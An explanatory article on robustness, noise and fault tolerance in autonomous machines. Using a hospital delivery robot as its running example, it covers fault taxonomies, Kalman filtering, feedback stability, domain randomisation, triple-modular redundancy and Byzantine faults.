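# Robustness, generalisation, and tolerance of noise and faults in autonomous machines

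## What robustness means for a machine that acts on its own

Robustness is a machine's ability to keep performing acceptably when conditions disturb it. Engineers want it in bridges and radios too, but it matters particularly in autonomous machines, such as driverless cars, warehouse robots and drones, which sense their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out without a person approving each step. Neural networks now control many of these machines. A neural network is a program built from simple connected units, and a training procedure uses examples to set the strength of the connections. A nurse pushing a trolley with a sticking wheel corrects for the pull without thinking, but a machine does so only if its design or training gave it a way to.

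A hospital robot, for example, carries medicines along a corridor. It finds the walls with a noisy range sensor, which times the return of a light pulse. One of the electric motors that drive its wheels may seize. One day a pipe bursts, and the robot comes to a stretch of floor under three centimetres of water, a situation that its programmers never considered and its training never included.

A robot's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into movements. A programmer can write the policy by hand ("if anything stands closer than half a metre, stop"), or a training procedure can produce it in the form of a neural network. Either way, the policy has to work with readings that are never quite right. When a wall is exactly 2 metres away, the sensor may return 1.97, then 2.04, then 2.01. This random variation is called noise. It also affects movement, so the same command to the wheels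 moves the robot slightly farther on some occasions than on others. Noise occurs even when every part is working, whereas a sensor that returned 2.00 whatever stood in front of it would be faulty despite showing no variation.

### From fault to failure

In everyday speech "fault", "error" and "failure" are near enough the same word. Engineers keep them apart, mostly along lines that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, drew up after more than two decades of committee work on the vocabulary. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, known or supposed, of an error. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, labels the steps between them, and the chain runs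 on from one system into the next:

fault → (activation) → error → (propagation) → failure → (causation) → fault in a larger system → …

Suppose a bearing in the hospital robot's left wheel motor leaves the factory with too little grease. This is a fault, but it stays dormant for months because the motor turns normally. On a hot afternoon the bearing binds and the motor seizes. The motor has failed, since its only function is to turn, and its failure is a fault in one component of the robot. The control program keeps adding up the wheel turns it has commanded, so the position in its memory drifts away from the true one. This wrong position is the error. When the program steers by it and the robot scrapes along a door frame, the robot has failed, and its failure is a fault in the medicine supply of the ward waiting for the delivery.

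Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. First, the system may never use the wrong value, or may overwrite it before using it, as when the robot passes a marker on the wall and resets its position. Second, the system may contain redundancy, meaning more than the job requires, such as a second estimate of position from the range sensor. Designers add most redundancy on purpose, though some is accidental. Fault tolerance, the ability to go on working acceptably with a faulty part, depends on stopping the effects of a fault before they cause a failure.

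The right response to a fault depends on how long the fault lasts. A permanent fault, like the seized motor, stays until somebody repairs it. A transient fault goes away by itself. For example, a burst of radio interference may corrupt one sensor message and leave the next one sound. A robot can get past a transient fault by repeating the measurement, but repeating a command will not free a seized motor, so the robot has to manage without it. Most engineers call a fault "intermittent" if it comes and goes, like a loose connector that breaks contact when the robot bumps over a door sill. Avižienis and colleagues instead use the word for both transient physical faults and design flaws whose triggering conditions are too intricate to reproduce at will, because the two look alike from outside. By their definition, a connector that lost contact at every sill would be a "solid" fault, because anyone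 could reproduce it.

If the robot then continues at a third of its speed, it shows graceful degradation, which means it loses performance gradually as damage grows. Designers can also plan the loss in steps. A specification may name degraded modes, such as slow, limited or emergency service, and Avižienis and colleagues call the drop into one of them a partial failure. The lowest step is usually a safe stop, a planned fallback in which the machine brings itself to a low-risk state, here by parking against the wall and calling for staff. A safe stop differs from a halt failure, in which activity ceases wherever the robot happens to be, which may be across the doorway of the operating theatre. An erratic failure, in which the machine keeps going but acts incorrectly, is worse than either in many settings.

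### The worst case and the average

To call the robot robust without naming the disturbances is to say very little. Write π for the robot's policy (strictly, for the whole machine that runs it), D for a stated set of disturbances, d for any one of them, and J(π, d) for performance under d, measured here as the share of deliveries that arrive on time. Then robustness is the worst score over the set:

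R(π, D) = min J(π, d), taken over all d in D

Learning theorists use the same formula turned upside down. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021), a paper on the theory of learning from examples, models robustness by replacing ordinary error with the maximum error over a pre-defined set of perturbations. The more usual measure of a machine is its average performance, which weights each condition by its probability P(d):

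A(π, P) = sum of P(d) × J(π, d), taken over all d in D

A machine can rank higher on one measure and lower on the other. Suppose the hospital compares a light, fast robot that has two motors to a heavier, slower one that has four. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Share of days | Two-motor robot | Four-motor robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor | 90% | 99% on time | 92% on time |
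| Heavy sensor noise | 8% | 95% | 90% |
| One motor seized | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| **Average** | | **96.9%** | **91.6%** |
| **Worst case** | | **10%** | **80%** |

For clean linen the hospital should probably buy the two-motor robot. For emergency drugs it should think hard about the 10%.

The average also depends on how often each condition occurs, which can change after the purchase. If the robots move to an older building with dusty floors, motors might seize on 20% of days and ordinary days fall to 72%. The two-motor robot's average would then drop to 80.9%, but the four-motor robot's only to 89.4%, so the four-motor robot would now have the higher average. With noise held at 8% of days, the two averages are equal when motors seize on about 9% of days. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of situations met in training and the mix met in use, and it can happen without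 any new kind of situation. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), a thesis on learning from flawed data, treats such differences as common and often subtle. The worst-case scores in the example stay the same, which is a good reason to use them when the probabilities can't be trusted.

The worst-case measure also has a weakness, because it depends on the choice of D. If D includes the flooded floor, the four-motor robot delivers nothing, because its motors are mounted low and the water shorts all of them at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. The two-motor robot, whose motors are higher, still delivers 40%. Its worst case remains 10% while the four-motor robot's falls to zero, so their robustness ranking reverses although neither machine has changed. If D also includes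 a locked fire door, which no robot can pass, every machine scores zero and the measure can't rank them. Somebody has to decide what to include in D, because the formula doesn't specify it.

Much of the disagreement over the word arises because people have different sets of disturbances in mind. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the machine-learning literature, found the notion ill-defined, with one large branch of work on deliberate attacks and another on natural disturbances. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) treats tiny adversarial changes to an image and much larger distribution shifts as two points on a spectrum. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which would leave out the badly greased bearing. Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial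 Intelligence*, requires a robust system to stay safe and successful despite a wider range of problems, including sensor failures, wrong models, changes in the world, operators' mistakes, cyberattack and breakdowns in human teams. None of these usages is wrong, but a claim of robustness in one sense may be useless to someone who needs another.

### Why noise, faults and novelty share a name

The formula does not require noise, broken parts and unforeseen situations to go together. They were already grouped by the mid-1990s, in an argument about how to build intelligent machines. Classical AI programs stored explicit statements about the world as symbols ("corridor 3 leads to ward B") and derived actions from them by rule. In *Symbols, patterns, and behavior*, Pfeifer reported the criticism that such programs lacked robustness, which he defined as tolerance of faults, tolerance of noise, and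 the capacity to generalise. Generalisation means acting correctly in cases that were neither programmed nor seen in training. Pfeifer called its absence the most important of the three defects. He accepted that a designer could provide explicitly for noise and for particular faults, but said that the program would break down in a situation nobody had defined beforehand.

Rolf Pfeifer wrote *Symbols, patterns, and behavior: towards a new understanding of intelligence* at the AI Lab of the University of Zurich. The paper is undated, but it draws on a talk he gave in Tokyo in April 1996 and cites other work as submitted to a conference that year, so 1996 is a safe date. A companion article with the same main title and the subtitle "beyond the information-processing metaphor" also appeared in 1996, in the *Encyclopedia of Microcomputers*. Pfeifer listed the criticism among the "well-known problems"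 of the classical approach and did not claim it as his own.

Pfeifer credited neural networks, then usually called connectionist models, with all three properties. His example was NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to pronounce English text. Randomly distorting its connection strengths, removing some connections and introducing errors in the encoding made little difference to its output, and it could pronounce words that were not in its training data. One program that turns letters into sounds is weak evidence that neural networks in general tolerate damage, and even weaker evidence about robots. Pfeifer also noted that people had fixed NETtalk's categories when they designed it and that the network had no contact with the world. He concluded that neural networks alone would not be enough and that researchers had to study machines with bodies.

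There is some mathematical reason to treat noise tolerance and generalisation together. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) calls a learning algorithm robust if its loss (the penalty for wrong answers) on a test case stays close to the training error whenever the test case is similar to a training case, and shows that a weak form of this property is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. A noisy reading of a familiar corridor is a similar case in this sense, and so is a corridor of slightly different width. A seized motor fits less well, because the change is in the machine rather than in the case it faces.

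The flood is the worst fit, because a range sensor aimed at the walls returns almost the same readings in a flooded corridor as in a dry one. A policy that treats similar inputs alike will therefore send the robot into the water.

### What a designer can list, and what nobody listed

Sensor noise and seized motors have one thing in common that the flood lacks: the designer wrote them down. Once a disturbance is on the list, engineers can estimate how often it occurs, reproduce it on a test bench and calculate a worst case. The flooded floor is a novel situation, one that matters for the task and that neither the program nor the training data covers. (Freshly painted walls may be new to the robot too, but if the paint affects neither its sensor nor its task they do not count.)

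In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) distinguishes "known unknowns", the uncertain aspects of the world about which a computer can reason explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", those that its models do not capture. According to an undated project abstract from his team for the Future of Life Institute, AI began with planning in closed, deterministic worlds, moved on to probabilistic models of uncertain ones, and now has to cope with open worlds, most of which the machine does not model. Established tools exist for known unknowns. In the abstract of a talk in Edinburgh, Dietterich (2018) names probabilistic inference and robust optimisation. In the notation above, robust optimisation means choosing the policy with the highest R.

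Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight's 1921 work. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines it as a lack of any quantifiable knowledge about some possible occurrence, as opposed to quantifiable risk. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) discusses an argument by Lehman and colleagues that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) excludes such uncertainty. It describes the world as a set of possible states with probabilities of moving between them. If a flooded floor is not among those states, the robot's model gives it no probability.

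The line is less sharp in practice. A hospital plumber would have put floods on the list, and the designers will add them after the first accident. Avižienis and colleagues count such an omission from the description of the environment as a fault in the specification, and note that people may recognise it only after the failure. But even a longer list will be incomplete, because the open world, as *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes it, contains unknown failure modes and novel categories and behaviours.

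A designer can sometimes plan a response to a problem without listing its possible causes. *Robustness*, an encyclopedia entry by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, separates prevention, which relies on testing a system under uncommon or stressful conditions, from recovery, which limits the damage when prevention fails. As an example of recovery, it describes a conversational support system that passes a query to a human agent when it is unsure how to answer. The hospital robot could likewise stop and call for help whenever its readings look strange, whatever the reason. But with only a range sensor pointed at the walls, it would not stop in the flooded corridor, because its readings would look normal.

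## Noisy sensors and imprecise motors: filtering, feedback and training with noise

Sensor noise is the best understood of the hospital robot's troubles, and the cheapest remedy is to measure again and take the mean. Suppose the range sensor's readings scatter around the true distance, and the error in one reading is unrelated to the error in the next. Then the mean of ten readings has a tenth of the variance of a single one. (Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the reading.)

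Real errors are seldom unrelated. A warm sensor may read slightly long for several minutes, so ten readings within one second share part of their error. Write s² for the variance of one reading, n for the number of readings and r for the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of the sum is n × s² from the readings themselves plus n(n − 1) × r × s² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

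variance of the mean = s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

With s² = 1, r = 0.2 and n = 10, the variance of the mean is 0.28, against 0.10 for independent readings. A thousand readings reduce it only to about 0.201, and no number of readings brings it below 0.2, which is the variance of the mean of five independent readings. Spare parts that share a cause of failure have a similar limit. To reduce the variance further, the robot needs a second source whose errors have other causes, such as a count of wheel turns. If the sensor always reads 3 cm too long, the mean will also be 3 cm too long.

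### Combining a prediction with a reading

Averaging also assumes that the distance stays the same while the readings come in. A robot that rolls at 1 metre per second and takes 20 readings per second covers nearly half a metre while it collects ten. The Kalman filter allows for this movement. It keeps an estimate of the distance and the variance of that estimate, and updates both whenever the robot moves or takes a reading.

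Suppose the robot's estimate of the distance to the end wall is 150 cm, with a variance of 3 square centimetres. It rolls 50 cm forward, and the imprecision of its wheels adds 1 to the variance. The predicted distance is now 100 cm with variance 4. The range sensor, whose own variance is 1, returns 105 cm. The filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading, by a fraction called the gain:

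gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 100 + 0.8 × (105 − 100) = 104 cm

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

Combining the prediction with the sensor reading gives an estimate with lower variance than either. If the robot's motion follows linear equations and the designer has specified the noise variances correctly, no other linear combination of the two has a smaller mean squared error.

The second condition matters because the filter calculates the variance without using the reading. It would report a variance of 0.8 even if the sensor had returned 500 cm. Suppose the sensor's true variance is 16, but the designer entered 1. The gain and the reported variance are both still 0.8, but the real variance of the estimate is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 16 = 10.4. Ignoring the sensor would have kept the variance at 4, and using the correct gain of 0.2 would have reduced it to 3.2. A designer can also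 make the filter rely too much on its prediction, by assuming that the wheels are perfect. The gain then shrinks with every reading until the filter almost ignores the sensor, and the estimate stays wrong when a wheel slips.

Sensor bias does more lasting harm. Suppose the robot stands still exactly 100 cm from the wall, with the same starting prediction, and its sensor reads 5 cm too long every time. After 20 readings, the estimate is 104.9 cm with a reported standard deviation of 0.2 cm, so the true distance is 22 standard deviations from the estimate.

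Engineers guard against such errors by comparing each reading with the prediction. In the worked step above, the difference between them should have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 cm. A difference of at least 5 cm would occur by chance about one time in forty, and a program might discard any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction. This check catches a sudden jump but not a steady bias, because once the estimate has moved to 105 cm, the readings agree with it. To detect the bias, the robot needs other evidence, such as a marker at a known place on the wall.

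### Feedback, and what delay does to it

A good estimate doesn't make the wheels any more precise. If they roll 3% short of every command, a robot that simply commands 20 metres will stop 60 cm short of the ward door. Feedback removes most of this error without anyone having to find its cause. The robot measures how far off it is, commands a correction in proportion, and measures again. Write e for the error at one step and k for the proportion, which engineers also call a gain:

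next e = (1 − k) × e

With k = 0.5, an error of 8 cm shrinks to 4, 2 and then 1 cm in three steps. If a sticking wheel adds 1 cm of error at every step, the error settles at 1/k, or 2 cm. Designers usually remove this remaining error by adding a second correction proportional to the accumulated past error.

Raising the gain k speeds up correction until k reaches 1. Between 1 and 2 the robot overshoots but settles. Above 2 each correction leaves a larger error than the one before. With k = 2.5, an error of 8 cm becomes −12 cm, then 18 cm, then −27 cm. A higher gain also passes more sensor noise into the movement. If R is the variance of a reading, the noise alone gives the robot's position a variance of kR/(2 − k), which is a third of R at k = 0.5 and three times R at k = 1.5.

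Delay lowers the gain at which a feedback loop becomes unstable. The limit is 2 without delay, 1 if each correction relies on a measurement one step old, and about 0.62 if the measurement is two steps old. At a gain of 1.5, an error of 8 cm dies out without delay, but with one step of delay it becomes −4, −16, −10, 14 and then 29 cm over the next five steps.

Engineers use two margins to describe how far a feedback loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the machine's true response can exceed the assumed one before the loop becomes unstable. For k = 0.5 with one step of delay it is 2, so the wheels may respond up to twice as strongly as the designer assumed. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees, where a full cycle is 360 degrees.

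### Optimal for noise, fragile to a wrong model

From the late 1950s engineers began to use computers to find the best controller. A standard method, linear quadratic (LQ) control, minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. *Control System Design*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives LQ control generous stability margins when the controller has exact values for everything it needs, with a gain margin from one half to infinity and a phase margin of 60 degrees. A real machine has only noisy readings, so engineers put a Kalman filter in front of the controller. The combination is called LQG, where the G stands for Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution of the noise. The slides list the space programme and aircraft design among its uses, and mention that good models are often available.

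*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that a linear-quadratic regulator loses its guaranteed stability margins when it relies on a Kalman filter's state estimates.

The proof is a counterexample less than two pages long. Doyle took a system with two state variables, one control input and one measured output, and multiplied the true strength of the input by a factor m, while the filter's model kept the nominal value m = 1. The loop is unstable whenever m is greater than

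1 + 1/(d × f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ is the intensity of the random disturbances. If both equal 1, an input 5.6% stronger than nominal is enough to make the loop unstable. If both equal 10,000, 0.01% is enough. The margin for a weaker input can shrink in the same way. A controller designed for tight control of a heavily disturbed machine can therefore be optimal for the stated noise but unstable if the motor's strength differs very slightly from its nominal value.

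The cause is that a wrong motor strength, unlike noise, shifts the filter's predictions systematically, and the optimisation doesn't account for this. In the notation of the hospital example, LQG finds the policy with the best average A over random disturbances, and that average doesn't measure tolerance of a wrong model. Doyle showed that an LQG controller can't be assumed robust without testing the particular design, not that every LQG controller is fragile. As a repair, he suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, although the filter is then no longer optimal.

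Robust control, which grew rapidly in the years that followed, handles model error by specifying a bounded set of possible models and looking for one controller that works acceptably for all of them. Suppose the wheels of the hospital robot with one step of delay may deliver anything from half to twice the commanded correction, depending on load and battery. If they always delivered the exact correction, the best gain would be 0.25, which in the long run removes about half the error per step. At half strength, the same gain removes only about 15%. A gain of 0.32 removes at least 20% at every strength in the range, and no other single gain has a better worst case. When the wheels deliver the exact correction, however, it removes 43%, compared with 50% for a gain of 0.25.

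This is a good trade-off if the range is right, but the guarantee covers only wheel strength. If a slower processor adds a second step of delay, the controller becomes unstable at double strength, because 2 × 0.32 is 0.64 and the limit is now 0.62.

### Training in many simulators at once

Engineers have no equations this simple for a robot hand that rolls a ball between its fingers, so they often train a neural network for such tasks by trial and reward in a simulator, where falls and dropped objects do no damage. The network can then fail on the real machine, because the simulator's friction, masses and delays are never exactly right, and training tends to produce a policy that exploits these errors.

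Domain randomisation is the usual answer. Instead of one simulator, training uses thousands of variants. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained an arm to push a puck to a target on a table and varied 95 quantities. These included the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck, the height of the table, the time between actions and the noise on the readings. Masses and friction stayed fixed within each attempt, while the noise and timing changed at every step. Write μ for one setting of all these quantities and ρ for the distribution from which the training program draws it. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

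the average, over μ drawn from ρ, of the expected total reward of π in simulator μ

This is an average, like A, whereas robust control uses the worst case. The difference matters for rare events. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a rare error in a robot's position estimate that puts the robot much nearer an obstacle than it should be. The collision is so damaging that it should influence the policy, but random sampling produces the error too rarely for training to find a response. The paper's method builds a statistical model of how reward depends on the policy and the simulator's settings, and uses it to choose the most informative settings to try next. Users don't have to identify the dangerous settings in advance, but somebody must have made those settings adjustable.

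OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) made domain randomisation famous. In its experiment, a five-fingered robot hand turned a block to one target orientation after another until it failed. Over ten trials, the policy trained with every randomisation reached a median of 13 targets in a row, while the policy trained with none reached a median of 0. Leaving out only the variation in physical quantities such as friction reduced the median to 2, and leaving out only the sensor noise reduced it to 8.5. The loss from leaving out sensor noise was modest, probably because the laboratory tracked the block with a very precise motion-capture system. When cameras supplied the block's position instead, leaving out the noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

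Learning the task in a single simulator took about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours on OpenAI's computers. Doing equally well in the randomised simulators took about 100 years, or 50 hours. Training also taught the network to identify which variant it was in. After the hand had handled the block for five seconds, the network's memory could be used to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Policies without memory reached a median of only 3 to 3.5 targets on the real hand.

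### What the choice of noise decides

*No Eyes, No Problem* (Deshmukh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters which quantities engineers vary during training. The team trained a four-fingered hand to circulate two Baoding balls, which people roll in the palm for exercise. The hand had no camera and relied on its joint positions and 16 touch sensors that reported only contact or no contact. The team added randomisations one at a time and ran each policy ten times on the real hand.

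| Varied in training | Speed in simulation (rotations per second) | Speed on the real hand | Mean rotations before a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball mass and friction | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| The same, plus a random limit on joint speed | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus touch sensors stuck on or off | 0.42 | 0.36 | 34.75 |

The policy that was fastest in simulation was the worst on the real hand. In the last row, training froze up to six of the twelve pressure pads at a random value at the start of each attempt, so the policy could not depend on any one pad. Strictly speaking, a stuck sensor is a fault, not noise. Runs in that row ranged from 2 to 74 rotations, and a separate run reached 112.5. The policy still used touch, since it completed only 5 rotations when the team blanked out the touch readings.

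The comparison has two weaknesses. All three policies ran on the real hand under a fixed speed limit, but the first had been trained without one. The team also did not test stuck sensors without the speed limit, so the jump in the last row may be due to the two together. Even so, a seventyfold improvement is hard to explain by chance, and it came from a disturbance that the first two training schemes lacked.

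Simulation alone would not have shown the need for randomisation and noise in training. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained one policy without either. In simulation it survived about as often as the randomised version, but such policies vibrated violently on the real bicycle and fell at once. A randomised policy finished an indoor course with a slalom, a jump and a flight of steps in 99% of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. If the true rate on hardware were 99%, two or more failures in ten runs would occur about 0.4% of the time, so some difference between simulation and hardware remained.

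Jenelten and colleagues analysed 67 runs on an outdoor mountain-bike trail. Twenty ended with the robot's wheels slipping on dry gravel, although training had varied the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.2. In another 14, the robot hit roots, narrow beams or thin tree trunks too small to appear in its map of the ground. More noise in training can't help much with these collisions, because the policy has no information about the obstacle.

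Widening every range of variation in training until it must include real conditions has drawbacks. *AffordSim* (2026) tested wider ranges on a task in which a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. One of the models tested was Pi 0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In the real tests, the banana's position varied within a 10 cm window. Pi 0.5 succeeded in 10% of trials after training with no variation in position, 50% after training with a 20 cm window and 40% with a 30 cm window. Each setting had only ten trials, so the final drop reflects one additional failure. The number of demonstrations also increased with the window, from 300 to 2,700, so some of the earlier gain may be due to extra data.

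There is better evidence of a conflict between clean and noisy training. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, point out that a model needs to be sensitive to fine detail in clean images but ignore it in corrupted ones. They therefore trained vision-language-action models first on increasingly corrupted images and instructions, then on clean ones. Task success for one of these models, OpenVLA, rose by up to 12.6% under kinds of corruption used in training and by up to 7.8% under kinds it had not been trained on.

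Careful measurement of a robot can reduce the need to vary its simulated training conditions. Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, trained the humanoid robot Atlas, 1.8 metres tall and about 100 kilograms, entirely in simulation to turn cartwheels and crawl on its stomach. They concentrated on modelling the motors accurately, and varied friction, mass, sensor noise and sudden pushes only moderately. Each skill took about ten hours of training on one graphics processor.

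### Which noise is a solved problem

Noise in the hospital robot's range sensor and wheels is a solved engineering problem because the errors are random and average out to zero, engineers can measure their size on a test bench, and the robot can take readings much faster than its position drifts. Under these conditions, a Kalman filter and a feedback loop with an adequate margin will keep the robot in the middle of the corridor. Robust control extends the guarantee to motors that are somewhat stronger or weaker than the data sheet specifies. These methods fail if the sensor develops a bias that no other source of information can reveal, the designer badly misjudges the variances, delays grow, or the machine changes by more than the controller was designed to allow.

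Domain randomisation works on machines that the older methods can't handle, but without a comparable guarantee. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that even versions that adjust their own ranges during training adapt only to the quantities someone selected. Engineers still find many of those quantities by watching the hardware fail. The bicycle robot kept slipping off its ramp, overshooting the steps or striking their front edge in ways the simulator had never produced. Jenelten and colleagues spent several months adjusting the randomisation and the course before these failures stopped.

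## Redundancy: reliable machines from unreliable parts

Filtering and feedback assume that the sensors and motors work. The oldest protection against the hospital robot's computer putting out wrong numbers is a spare. With two computers, the robot can detect a fault when their outputs differ, but it can't tell which one is wrong, so it needs something simpler to fall back on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such arrangements. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors controlled the slats and flaps of the wings, and a lasting difference between them disconnected the system, leaving backup procedures for the rest of the flight. On Swedish railways, signals turned red if their two programs disagreed. A third unit allows a machine to keep working, because two healthy units can outvote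 a faulty one.

### Two out of three

Engineers define the reliability R of a unit as the probability that it works for a stated time under stated conditions. A two-out-of-three system works if all three units work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do. There are three ways to choose the one that fails, each with probability R²(1 − R). If the units fail independently and the voter never fails, the reliability of the system is

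R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

With R = 0.9 this gives 0.972, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%. With R = 0.99 the chance falls from 1% to 0.03%, and in general the proportional reduction is larger for more reliable units. At R = 0.5 voting changes nothing, and below that it lowers reliability. For example, three units with R = 0.4 make a system with a reliability of 0.352.

The result looks worse over a long period. Suppose each unit has a constant failure rate k, so that its reliability after time t is exp(−kt) and its mean life is 1/k. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, give the reliability of the trio as

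3 exp(−2kt) − 2 exp(−3kt)

The trio's mean life is the area under this curve, 3/(2k) − 2/(3k) = 5/(6k), which is a sixth shorter than a single unit's. The first failure among the three units comes after 1/(3k) on average, and the second after a further 1/(2k). The trio then loses its majority, although one unit still works.

Mean life is the wrong measure for a robot that technicians can inspect every night. What matters to the hospital is whether the robot gets through its shift. With units that last 1,000 hours on average, the chances of failure are:

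| Time without repair | One unit | Two-out-of-three system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 100 hours | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 693 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 hours | 63% | 69% |

Over a ten-hour shift, the trio is about 34 times less likely to fail than a single unit, because two units rarely fail in so short a time. The advantage lasts only if someone replaces the first failed unit before a second fails.

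Because a spacecraft has no technicians to repair its computer, Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed dividing the computer into small modules, triplicating each one and voting after each. In their example, a computer without this redundancy has a 37% chance of running for as long as its mean life. Dividing it into 60 triplicated modules with perfect voters raises the chance to 95%. If the voting circuits have a reliability of 0.999, reaching 95% takes 67 modules and about 3.2 times the original equipment. The best possible result with these voters is 98.8%, which takes 1,000 modules and six times the original equipment. Beyond that point, the extra voters cause more failures than they prevent.

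Cost still limits redundancy in cars. In The Robot Report's *Researchers investigate how to design low-cost, highly reliable robots* (2024), the computer scientist Yuhao Zhu gives the example of Tesla's cars, which carry two driving chips in case one fails, at double the cost. Zhu would give less protection to the software that processes camera images, which already tolerates faults fairly well, and more to the software that plans the route and commands the steering.

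### When the voters fail too

A voter is usually small, and engineers can often make it far more reliable than the units it compares. Von Neumann (1952) asked what a designer can do when the voter is no more reliable than those units. He presented this work, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, in lectures in 1952 and published it in 1956.

In his model a signal is either yes or no, and the basic part is a majority gate, which has three inputs and puts out whatever at least two of them carry. Suppose that the inputs are three copies of one signal, each wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of them is then wrong with probability T = 3p² − 2p³, by the same reasoning as before. The gate itself errs with probability e. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right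 and the gate errs:

new p = (1 − e)T + e(1 − T) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

If each gate errs with probability e = 0.01 and a poor signal is wrong with probability p = 0.1, successive stages of voting bring p to 0.0374, 0.0140, 0.0106 and then 0.0103, where it stays. The final error rate can't fall below 0.01, because the last gate errs that often whatever its inputs. The remaining 0.0003, close to 3e², comes from errors in earlier stages. In a chain of a hundred such gates that passed the signal on without voting, even a perfect signal would come out wrong 43% of the time.

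Correction breaks down when the gates are too poor. To find the limit, write p = ½ − a, where a is the signal's advantage over a coin toss. The formula becomes

new a = (1 − 2e)(1.5a − 2a³)

Voting multiplies a small advantage by at most 1.5, and the gate's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2e. The advantage can persist only if 1.5 × (1 − 2e) is greater than 1, so e must be less than 1/6. If the gates err at least one time in six, each further stage of voting weakens the signal until it carries no information.

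The limit of one sixth applies to the easiest job, restoring copies of one signal. When a gate computes something, its inputs may correctly differ, and a single wrong input can then change the output, so input errors add up instead of being outvoted. Von Neumann's full construction, which alternates computing and restoring, needs e below 0.0073. It also roughly triples the number of gates with each step of the calculation, so 160 steps would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, somewhat more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

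His second design grows much more slowly. It carries each signal on a bundle of wires and counts it as a yes if at least 93% of them are on, and as a no if at most 7% are. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes and a gate error rate of 0.005 needs about 14,000 wires in each bundle to keep errors to one every eight hours. Von Neumann called this impractical for the technology of his day. Digital hardware then became so reliable that engineers largely set the problem aside. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) returns to it for language models on low-energy chips.

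### Faulty units that send different values

Voting can fail even with perfect voters if they receive different inputs. Suppose the hospital robot has one computer for each wheel, and an obstacle detector sends its reading to both. A faulty detector sends "clear" to the left computer and "blocked" to the right one. The left wheel keeps turning while the right wheel brakes, and the robot swings into the wall.

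Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. A solution must ensure that all healthy receivers use the same value and that, if the sender is healthy, this is the value it sent.

It seems enough for the two wheel computers to exchange what they received. But consider what reaches the left computer in two cases:

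- The detector is healthy and sends "clear" to both. The right computer is faulty and reports that it received "blocked". The left computer must use "clear", because a healthy detector sent it.
- The detector is faulty and sends "clear" to the left and "blocked" to the right. The right computer is healthy and correctly reports "blocked".

The left computer receives the same messages in both cases, so it must also use "clear" in the second. By the same argument, the right computer must use "blocked", so the two wheels respond to different values. Exchanging more messages does not help, because a faulty unit can keep its reports consistent with the false account.

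Adding a fourth unit, a brake computer that also receives the detector's reading, solves the problem. Each of the three receivers forwards the value it got to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If one receiver is faulty, each healthy one still holds two correct values. If the detector is faulty, all three receivers are healthy and hold the same three values, so they reach the same majority, or use the same default if there is none.

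In general, tolerating f faulty units takes at least 3f + 1 units. Suppose 3f units were enough. Then three computers could each simulate f of them, and one faulty computer would corrupt only f simulated units. Three computers could therefore tolerate one fault, which the argument above rules out. Tolerating two faults thus takes at least seven units, and tolerating three takes at least ten. If each faulty unit sent the same wrong value to all the others, majority voting would need only five units for two faults and seven for three.

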